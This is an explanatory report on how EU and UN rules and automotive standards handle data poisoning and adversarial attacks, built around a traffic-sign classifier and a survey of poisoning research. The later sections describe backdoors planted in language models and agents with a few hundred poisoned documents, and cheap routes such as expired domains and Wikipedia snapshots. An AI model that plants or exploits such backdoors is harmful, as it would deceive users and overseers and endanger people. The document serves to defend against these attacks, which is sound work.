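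The Article requires solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and it requires measures against particular attacks only where appropriate. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that are appropriate to the system's purpose. The Act leaves the provider to choose these thresholds in the first instance, but the provider must be able to justify them.

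A reasonable argument for this approach is that one law covers software that ranks job applicants, reads medical scans or manages traffic, and a tolerable error rate for one use could be absurd for another. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the Act's robustness requirements, reports that the Commission's research centre wants the standards to consist of a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Such requirements can hardly set one threshold for everybody, so providers get little help choosing their own. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, wrote a list of guiding questions with staff from a bank because, in their view, the Act gives limited operational guidance. They also point out that a provider who builds on someone else's general-purpose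 model remains responsible for the finished system but may not get the technical information needed to show compliance.

### The draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act

European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a system whose provider follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" is limited to those requirements, as the Commission's request to the standards bodies states. Following a cited standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show compliance by other means.

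CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026) is the draft intended for Article 15(5). CEN and CENELEC are the other two official European standards organisations. The draft has separate sections on data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial attacks, each with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. Other clauses cover testing resistance to poisoning, what the attacker in an adversarial test knows about the model, which events trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria.

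This would bring an assessor much closer to the model than ISO/IEC 27001 does. The draft covers management systems only in an informative annex of recommended organisational controls, so a provider would not need an ISO certificate to conform. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. However, the introduction allows a provider to use an alternative measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided that it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. The introduction also sensibly disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks, so a successful attack would not by itself show that a provider had failed to follow the standard.

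The draft has no legal effect yet. National bodies received it for comment in May 2026, and the German consultation ran until 15 July, according to the listing by DIN, Germany's standards body. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and marks the draft as not harmonised, meaning the Commission has not cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a standard for the AI Act may skip the formal vote if the consultation ends positively. The two organisations would then deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a national body that found its poisoning tests too weak might have to wait until the second edition for stronger ones.

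### Quality management and conformity assessment

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality-management system, which the provider may fit to the size of its organisation. The quality-management system must have written procedures for design, testing, risk management, incident reporting and data management, including collecting, labelling and filtering data. The Article does not mention poisoning or adversarial inputs.

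The matching standard, EN 18286, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said in July that the standard "changes everything". EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes it as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 in particular, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls it the structural backbone of the planned standards. Its effect on poisoning is more limited, because a provider can now follow a recognised standard on how to organise its testing, but the standard on which attacks to test for is still a draft.

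Under Article 43, the provider checks compliance through internal control, without a notified body, for most of the uses in Annex III, including the road authority's system. The provider verifies that its quality-management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process matches the documentation. The staff who accepted a 5% success rate for attackers might also be the ones who conclude that the system satisfies Article 15(5), although a market authority could later disagree.

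Stricter rules apply to biometric systems, such as face recognition. A provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body. Most providers of biometric systems would presumably have to do so while prEN 18282 remains a draft, unless the Commission issues its own specifications instead.

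The notified body assesses the quality-management system and examines the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Where relevant, it can demand access to the training data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only when other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient. These powers go well beyond those of an ordinary process auditor. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider to confirm that it maintains its quality-management system, and these audits can include further tests.

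Safety components in products such as medical devices go through the assessment procedure set by the law for that product, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a legal commentary, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines prevent manufacturers from using this option to avoid high-risk classification.

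A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and described in its first assessment do not count as substantial. If monthly retraining of the road authority's classifier fits this exception, one assessment could cover many sets of parameters. That would give the provider more flexibility than the Common Criteria rule, under which each new version is a changed product. But poisoned pictures could enter the training data in the seventh month without triggering a new assessment.

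### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and stresses that the obligations themselves have not changed. The amending law's recitals refer to delays in preparing standards. The postponement gives providers more time, but it also allows the choice of a threshold to be put off.

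According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the high-risk rules apply to operators of systems already in service on those dates only if the design later changes significantly. A classifier that the road authority buys in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15(5) for years. Retraining with new pictures changes what the classifier does but not its code or architecture, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is a significant design change.

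### Cybersecurity laws that overlap with the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network. It requires a level of cybersecurity "appropriate" to the risks. Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they use third-party components. A recital mentions data poisoning and adversarial attacks as vulnerabilities to consider when assessing the risks of a high-risk AI system, but the essential requirements do not mention them.

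Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system covered by both that act and the AI Act is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities also comply, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The third condition is important for learned components because, without it, a manufacturer could secure a camera's network connection, fix reported software flaws promptly, and claim to have dealt with poisoned training images as well.

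A high-risk system can also be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it is certified under a scheme of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under Article 42(2), the presumption applies only once the *Official Journal* has cited the scheme, and only to the requirements the certificate covers. A certificate for the encryption chip in the road authority's camera would therefore not create a presumption about the camera's training data.

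In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would, among other changes, extend European certification to an organisation's "cyber posture". A company could then obtain a certificate for its own security as well as for its products, which might save it from repeating the same evidence for different customers. The company's certificate would not seem to satisfy Article 42(2) of the AI Act, which refers to certified AI systems, not certified providers. Buyers could easily confuse the two kinds of certificate if they carried similar European branding.

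### The United States and Singapore

NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and one of its three focus areas is the security of AI systems themselves, including their data and supply chains. It describes outcomes to pursue, but each organisation sets its own priorities and decides how far to go. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which select and adapt controls from its security catalogue, SP 800-53, for particular uses of AI. An overlay for companies that fine-tune predictive models would identify the general controls that matter most for the training data. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue for their own systems, so the overlays may have more practical effect there than in private companies.

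Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI and machine-learning systems it acquires. The framework must address adversarial tampering and supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. The department may build on existing schemes such as its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which examines how contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. The section permits the department either to add questions about training data to that scheme, which would still mainly examine the contractor, or to require contractors to test each model against specified attacks, which would be closer to product evaluation.

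Singapore's Cyber Trust mark certifies organisations at one of five levels, and the country's Cyber Security Agency extended it to AI security in 2025. The mark is awarded to an organisation, not a particular model, so a buyer should ask about its scope, as with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

### The classifier in the car

The road authority's version of the classifier would probably fall under Article 15(5), but different rules apply to the version in the car. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a vehicle's lane-assistance system as a safety component because its failure could endanger people. But only limited parts of the AI Act apply directly to motor vehicles and civil aviation, and its requirements are meant to be taken up in the laws for those sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle-safety regulation. The car maker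 must therefore look mainly to UN Regulation No. 155, which requires a certified system of cybersecurity processes, and to the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434. Neither was written specifically for machine-learning components.

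## A worked case of vehicle approval with a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose the car maker buys the camera and connects it to the brakes. If the classifier detects a stop sign and the driver does not react, the car slows down by itself. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, the car maker then needs a government approval authority to issue a certificate for the company's Cyber Security Management System (CSMS) and an approval for the vehicle type.

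### The company's certificate

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) defines a cyber security management system (CSMS) as a risk-based approach that sets out an organisation's processes, responsibilities and governance for treating cyber threats to vehicles. The car maker must have processes for finding and rating risks, testing vehicles, monitoring for attacks, responding to them in a reasonable time, and managing its dependence on suppliers. The CSMS must cover each vehicle type from development through production and until the last vehicle of that type has left the road.

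The car maker applies with a description of its CSMS and a signed declaration. The authority, or a technical service (a test organisation that works for it), checks whether the company has the processes. The certificate is valid for at most three years, so one issued on 1 March 2027 would expire by 1 March 2030. The authority may check the company at any time during that period and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

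Up to this point the procedure resembles an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, but the car maker has less freedom to choose its scope. The CSMS must be relevant to the vehicle type the car maker wants approved, so a certificate covering a single department would not be enough. Losing the certificate also has more serious consequences, because the authority may then withdraw approval of the vehicles concerned.

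Each authority decides how to judge a CSMS, within limits. It must tell the other authorities about its methods and minimum performance levels, and they can comment. Italy's are in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). The Italian auditors spend up to six days reading documents and up to five on site, and give each of 14 requirements a score of 0, 1 or 2. To pass, a company needs an average of at least 1.7, or 24 points out of 28, with no zeros. It can therefore pass with a score of 1 on up to four requirements, which could include those on identifying risks and managing suppliers. The cybersecurity expert on the team needs five years in a technical service and a course of at least 40 hours on the regulation and on ISO/SAE 21434, but the minimum qualifications do not mention machine learning.

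The Italian methods also list ISO/IEC 27001 certificates as possible evidence that a car maker manages its suppliers. The camera supplier's certificate for its customer portal could end up in the car maker's file, although it does not cover the training pictures. A good auditor should object, because the same methods count it as a failing to take vendors' claims at face value. Also according to the methods, a car maker can hardly impose requirements beyond its suppliers' own suppliers. The firm that labels the pictures is at that second level, and a stranger who contributes pictures to a public dataset has no contract with anybody.

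### The approval of the vehicle type

For the vehicle type, the authority or technical service first checks documents to confirm that the car maker has collected and verified information from its suppliers, assessed the risks, built in suitable protection and tested it. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment was not exhaustive, the protection was not proportionate to the risks, or the tests were insufficient.

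It must also test a vehicle of the type, which an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor does not have to do. These tests check whether a sample of the car maker's documented measures is in the vehicle. For example, an engineer might connect a laptop to the camera and try to load a classifier without a valid digital signature, which the camera should reject. But a classifier with a backdoor and a valid signature would load normally, and the car would pass.

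The regulation directs the sampling mainly, though not only, at risks that the car maker's own assessment rates as high. If the car maker has overlooked poisoning, it will have documented no measure against it, and the engineer will have nothing to check. If it has rated poisoning as a low risk, the engineer will probably test for other risks instead, because the Italian methods allow at most two days for repeating tests on the vehicle.

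### Reports and changes after approval

At least once a year, the car maker must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protective measures still work. If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the CSMS certificate. The vehicles must also support the monitoring and provide data for investigating attacks.

This will be difficult for a classifier. Suppose the classifier has the yellow-square backdoor described earlier, and the car drives past a stop sign marked with the square. The log may show only that the classifier reported a speed-limit sign, which looks like an ordinary mistake. An investigator would need the picture to see the square, but the regulation does not require cars to store pictures, and storing them could raise privacy problems.

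The car maker must also notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity, or the documentation that the regulation requires. The authority can accept the change or ask for further assessment and tests. Retraining that makes the classifier easier to fool surely changes its cybersecurity performance, but a car maker might see nothing to report because the architecture is unchanged. The car maker would have to repeat its attack tests after retraining to know whether it had a duty to notify.

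### Poisoned pictures and the threat list

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every car maker must consider, such as dishonest staff with access to a server, forged software updates and infected USB sticks. It also lists numbered mitigations. The text in force since 10 January 2025 mentions neither training data nor learned models, so a car maker has to look for the closest entries.

Suppose the attacker with the yellow squares adds his mislabelled stop signs to a public collection of road-sign pictures. The camera supplier downloads the collection, trains its classifier on it, and sends the updated classifier to the cars.

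Entry 12.3 covers software that somebody manipulated before the update process, although the process itself is intact. This fits the case fairly well if manipulation through the training data counts. A lawyer could reply that nobody touched the software and that the training program did what its programmers intended. The mitigation listed for the entry is a secure update procedure, which in this case would still deliver the backdoor to every car.

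Entry 27.1 fits better because it covers compromised parts or supplies, including software "engineered to enable an attack". The supplier did not know that its classifier had been engineered this way, but the entry does not require it to know. The mitigation is to follow best practices for cybersecurity in hardware and software development. The entry leaves the car maker and the authority to decide whether those practices include checking training images.

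Entry 4.1 covers forged messages, such as false satellite-positioning signals or messages from a non-existent car. Its mitigation, M10, requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. M10 does not apply to the training pictures, because they went to the supplier, not the car. It does apply to the update, and would stop an attacker who swapped the classifier in transit. But neither M10 nor the checksum on the supplier's portal protects against a backdoor that entered earlier, through the pictures.

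### A sticker on a sign

Now suppose the training data is clean, and the attacker puts a patterned sticker on the stop sign that makes an ordinary classifier misread it. Entry 4.1 arguably covers the altered sign as a falsified message to the car, but M10 would still be useless because a painted sign has no signature to verify. The car can check that the picture came from its own camera and that nobody changed it inside the car, but both checks would pass.

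Entry 16.3 covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". A laser pointed at the camera lens would clearly qualify if "sensors" means all sensors and not just wireless ones. The sticker does not interfere with the camera, which records it accurately. The listed mitigation is to apply security controls to systems with remote access, and this attack does not use remote access.

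The closest entry is 32.1, on physical manipulation, which gives the example of a magnet that falsifies the reading of a gearbox sensor. Like the sticker, the magnet changes what a sensor measures without anyone breaking into a computer. But an attacker can put a sticker on a sign without access to the car. For entry 32.1, the annex lists measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which might keep people away from the gearbox but cannot protect a road sign.

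The annex makes a more useful suggestion under entry 20.3, on tampering with monitoring systems, which is to compare data from different sources. The car could compare the classifier's output with a digital map and detect when the classifier reports a speed limit where the map has a stop sign. This would work against both the yellow square and the sticker, because the comparison does not depend on why the classifier is wrong. It would not work for a temporary roadworks sign that is missing from the map. The car maker also has to decide which source to trust, since a car that always relied on the map might brake for a sign that the council has removed.

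### The duty to consider other risks

The threat list is a minimum. Under paragraph 7.3.3, the car maker must consider the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk". If the listed mitigations are irrelevant or insufficient, paragraph 7.3.4 requires the car maker to use another appropriate mitigation. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, following the UN's 2022 interpretation document, expects car makers to consider all probable sources of risk and to keep up with new threats. A car maker could hardly claim today to be unaware of poisoned training data or stickers on signs.

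The regulation covers both attacks on paper, but leaving them off the list still has a practical effect. The regulation expressly names failure to consider a threat in Annex 5 as a ground for refusing approval. If the car maker has left out poisoning, the authority must first argue that it is a relevant risk for this car. An assessor who works down the list will notice a missing answer to entry 12.3, but may not notice that the car maker has omitted a threat with no entry. The car maker may also consider poisoning and dismiss it, because the Italian methods allow ratings such as "not relevant" or "negligible" even for listed threats if the car maker can justify them.

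The amendments now under discussion would not change this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the responsible UN working party adopted a draft Supplement 4 in September 2026 to clarify the regulation's scope. It also adopted guidance on transformed vehicles, such as a van another company has converted into an ambulance. Votes on both are due in March 2027.

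Summaries of other 2026 proposals on GlobalAutoRegs do not mention training data either. Five countries want the same authority to issue the CSMS certificate and the vehicle approval, so that it can assess them together. Britain has outlined a separate approval for components, which might eventually let the camera supplier apply for its own. Britain has also proposed changes to Annex 5 to deal with attacks that reach an automated vehicle through the company operating it. A similar change could presumably extend the annex to training data.

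### Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434

Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Many of the terms and steps come from ISO/SAE 21434, which the Italian authority accepts but does not require as a basis for evidence. The standard's procedure is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, note that the standard sets out what an analyst should do but not how to do it.

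ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines the terms used here. The analyst starts with an asset, something of value that needs protection. Here the asset is the classifier, and the property to protect is its integrity. A damage scenario is a harmful consequence for a road user. In this case, the car fails to slow down at a junction and hits a cyclist. The analyst rates the scenario's impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Since the cyclist could die, the safety impact is severe.

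The analyst next identifies the threat scenario, which is the potential cause of the damage. Here, somebody plants a backdoor that makes the classifier read marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. An attack path is a set of deliberate actions that would lead to the threat scenario, such as adding pictures to the public collection, waiting for the supplier to train on them, and sticking a yellow square on a sign. The analyst rates the path's feasibility from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one.

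Impact and feasibility together give the risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

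They also reproduce a worked example from the standard. An attacker breaks into a car's navigation computer over Bluetooth and sends a false signal that turns off the headlamps at night. The impact is severe and the feasibility medium, so the risk is 4. The same headlamp system has a camera that detects oncoming cars and dips the beam. In their example, the threat to this function is an attacker who floods the car's network with messages, not one who fools the camera.

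Where the analyst draws the boundary can determine whether the analysis covers poisoning. ISO/SAE states that systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, are not in the standard's scope, although an analyst can consider them. If the car maker's analysis begins when the finished classifier arrives, it will cover who could replace the file but not where the training pictures came from. The car maker and the camera supplier are supposed to have an agreement that divides the work between them. If the agreement omits the training data, each may assume that the other has analysed it.

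The standard allows a broader analysis because it defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and its first example is a missing requirement or specification. A classifier whose only requirement is "recognise stop signs" has this weakness.

### Two ratings of the same attack

Suppose two analysts at the car maker, Anna and Ben, rate the attack path through the public picture collection. They use the standard's attack-potential method, which awards points for everything the attacker needs. More points mean a harder, and therefore less feasible, attack. The points in the table come from *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), which reproduces the standard's example values. Its own ratings concern hardware attacks, so the levels Anna and Ben choose for poisoning are invented for illustration.

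| Factor | Levels and points | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17; longer 19 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 4 |
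| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low | 8, high | 34, very low |
| Risk at severe impact | From the matrix | 5 | 2 |

Anna assumes that the attacker follows a published method and needs less than a month. The attacker needs no inside knowledge because the supplier has named the picture collection in a conference talk, and the collection accepts contributions at any time. Ben assumes that the supplier filters its pictures and that the attacker will need confidential details about the filter and several months of trial and error to get past it. The supplier also downloads the collection only once a year. Anna and Ben agree that an ordinary computer is enough for the attack.

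Both analysts followed the procedure and added correctly. Anna's risk value is the highest on the scale, above that of the headlamp attack, while Ben's is the lowest possible for a severe impact. Elapsed time accounts for half of the 26-point difference between their totals. If either analyst used the other's figure for elapsed time and changed nothing else, the total would be 21, which gives a low feasibility and a risk of 3.

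This sensitivity comes partly from the scale, which gives 4 points for an attack that takes up to a month and 17 for one that takes up to six months. A disagreement about whether an attack takes four weeks or six therefore changes the score by 13 points, more than the difference between a layman and a team of experts. The older EVITA scheme, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, gives only 10 points for up to six months. Under that scheme, Anna's total after the change would be 14 instead of 21.

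Ratings of better-studied attacks also vary. Breier and Hou show that one attack, in which an electromagnetic pulse disturbs a check on the car's software, can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on whether anyone has published the method and how easily the attacker can reach the part. With a major impact, the risk ranges from 1 to 4. They also cite earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. When Marques and colleagues rated the headlamp attack with data from a public catalogue of attack patterns, they got a risk of 3 instead of the standard's 4.

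The standard also has a simpler example method based only on how close the attacker must get. An attack over a network has high feasibility, and one that needs physical access has very low feasibility. Anna could point out that the attacker uploads his pictures over the internet and never touches the car. Ben could answer that somebody has to stick a yellow square on a sign. The method would give a risk of 5 if Anna was right and 2 if Ben was, so it would not settle their disagreement.

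Anna and Ben might also disagree about the impact. If the car only displays the sign on the dashboard, the driver can still see the real one and stop, so a rating of moderate would be reasonable. Anna's risk value would then be 3 and Ben's 1. The camera supplier may not know which of its customers connect the camera to the brakes, so it has to assume a use in its analysis. The impact scale stops at severe, which one possible death already reaches, so a backdoor copied to half a million cars cannot be rated higher. EVITA, by contrast, has a separate top level for fatal injuries in several vehicles.

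Ben may also have missed an easier path, in which an employee of the annotation firm changes the labels directly. If this takes up to a month (4 points) and requires a proficient attacker (3) with restricted knowledge (3) and standard equipment (0), and the window of opportunity is easy (1), the total is 11 and the feasibility is high. The most feasible path determines the rating, so the risk of the threat scenario would be 5 even if Ben were right about the public collection.

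### What the rating decides

A car maker that accepts Anna's rating has a strong reason to reduce the risk, perhaps by checking the classifier's output against a map or paying for tests that look for backdoors. If it accepts Ben's, it may leave the risk as it is and record its reasons as a cybersecurity claim under the standard. The authority also concentrates its sampled tests on high risks, so Ben's lower rating could make it less likely that anybody tests whether that rating was justified.

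Breier and Hou address this problem in hardware by proposing that analysts give no credit for a component's resistance until the required evidence exists. For the most serious cases, they want test results that the analysts can review, because a description of the protection does not show how strong it is. The rule is not part of ISO/SAE 21434, but it seems just as sensible for training data. Ben's 17 points for time depend on the supplier's filter. Until the supplier shows how many poisoned pictures the filter catches, and how few would be enough to plant a backdoor, the car maker should use Anna's figure.

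### AI safety and automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Unlike Annex 5, it addresses learned components and their datasets directly. It focuses mainly on components that behave unsafely because of their own errors and limitations, for example because the training set contains too few signs covered in snow. A supplier that follows it should know much more about what its pictures show and why it chose them, which would help an investigator who suspected poisoning. But a dataset can have the right mixture of weather, countries and signs and still contain a few hundred pictures from an attacker, so ISO/PAS 8800 complements a TARA but does not replace it.

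UN rules on driver assistance and automated driving add duties after a car goes on sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation No. 171 on driver-assistance systems requires manufacturers to demonstrate a safety management system to the authority every three years and report each year on how the systems operate. The UN text on fully automated driving, numbered 185 in a June 2026 version on GlobalAutoRegs, also covers data recording and fallback, meaning what the vehicle does when it cannot continue normally.

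These duties could help with learned components because they concern how the system behaves on the road, whatever the cause. If the car starts missing stop signs in one town, the carmaker may find out without first suspecting an attack. However, a backdoor could remain undetected through years of good reports if nobody had yet used its trigger.

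## How much poisoned data changes a model, and what detects it

Anna and Ben disagreed largely because neither knew how many poisoned pictures an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, or how many of them the supplier's filter would catch. Researchers have measured both for particular attacks, but most of the recent experiments concern language models, so the camera supplier could not copy their figures directly into its risk assessment.

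### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data mainly as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, since most attackers could not supply even 0.1% of a huge dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models normally train on more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model had 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest at the same ratio.

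The researchers tested a simple backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and treated a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The results were similar across model sizes even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

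The researchers found the same pattern when they made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, a given number of poisoned examples succeeded about as often among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. If this also holds for images, the camera supplier cannot protect itself by adding more clean pictures. Collecting them from more public sources might help the attacker, who would have more places to plant poisoned ones.

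The experiment does not show that 250 documents can plant every kind of backdoor in every model. The backdoors it tested made models produce gibberish or change language, which are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex ones need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the most advanced models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

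### Experiments with other behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour in agents, which are models that can run commands on a user's computer. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean data for the later stages of training. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was less vulnerable to the first type, with a success rate of 13.1%.

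A dose of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When the researchers used only 2,500, with the less effective type of trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. The effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiment, even though the dose was ten times as large. This suggests that complex behaviour needs more poison, but the figure comes from a single training run, and the clean training afterwards may also have weakened the backdoor. In a run with 50,000 documents, the success rate was 0.8%, and Hu and colleagues attribute this lower rate to noise.

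In another experiment, larger models lost more of the poison's effect after further training on clean instructions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. At a dose of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After the further training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The two largest models kept less than 15% of the original effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. The two teams studied different behaviours, so their results do not contradict each other, but a supplier could not have predicted one from the other.

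The percentage of poisoned examples sometimes matters at least as much as the number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a chosen subject. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. For random corruption, which lowers a model's general quality, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage also depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. A standard therefore cannot set a single safe amount of poisoned data.

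### Medical misinformation and ordinary test scores

Poisoning does not require a trigger. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests did not change.

Ordinary tests also failed to detect poisoning in other experiments. In the agent experiment, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), on fine-tuning models that reason step by step, reports that poisoning 2% of the training data raised an attack's success rate from zero to over 80%, while scores on standard tests remained stable.

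Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the relations between them. The screen flagged 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall), and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Like checking a classifier's output against a digital map, this method needs an independent record of what is true.

### What it costs to poison a public dataset

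An attacker must first get his data into the training set. Some image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, so each user has to download the pictures. If a web domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. For LAION-400M, this is about 40,000 pictures.

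They then tested the effect on a private copy. In 60% of cases, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give a particular picture the wrong label they had chosen. They did not poison any public dataset, and they found no evidence that anyone had used the method against the two datasets they checked.

The researchers also studied Wikipedia, which publishes periodic copies of its articles that many developers use for training. If someone vandalises an article just before the copy is made, the vandalism stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents, though bans and limits on editing would probably prevent this in practice. They recommended copying articles in a random order or waiting before including recent edits.

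After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six image datasets, including LAION-400M, published a SHA-256 hash for each picture, a checksum that an attacker cannot practically reproduce with a different picture. The researchers also added an option to a popular download program that checks the hashes and can reject changed pictures. This blocks the expired-domain attack for anyone who uses the option, but three datasets published after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

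The check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A camera supplier that used the check on such a dataset would lose about 60% of the available pictures. Like the checksum on the supplier's portal, the hashes cannot reveal changes made before they were computed.

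Comments on public web pages are another possible route into training data. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment intended for a randomly chosen page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final dataset:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the chance that a comment survives conversion to plain text, and the chance that the page then passes the quality filters. At this rate, an attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. The researchers simulated the process instead of posting comments on real sites, and they used one publicly available set of filters, so the chance may differ for other developers. They also concluded that online advertisements were unlikely to get into the data.

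### Filtering the training data

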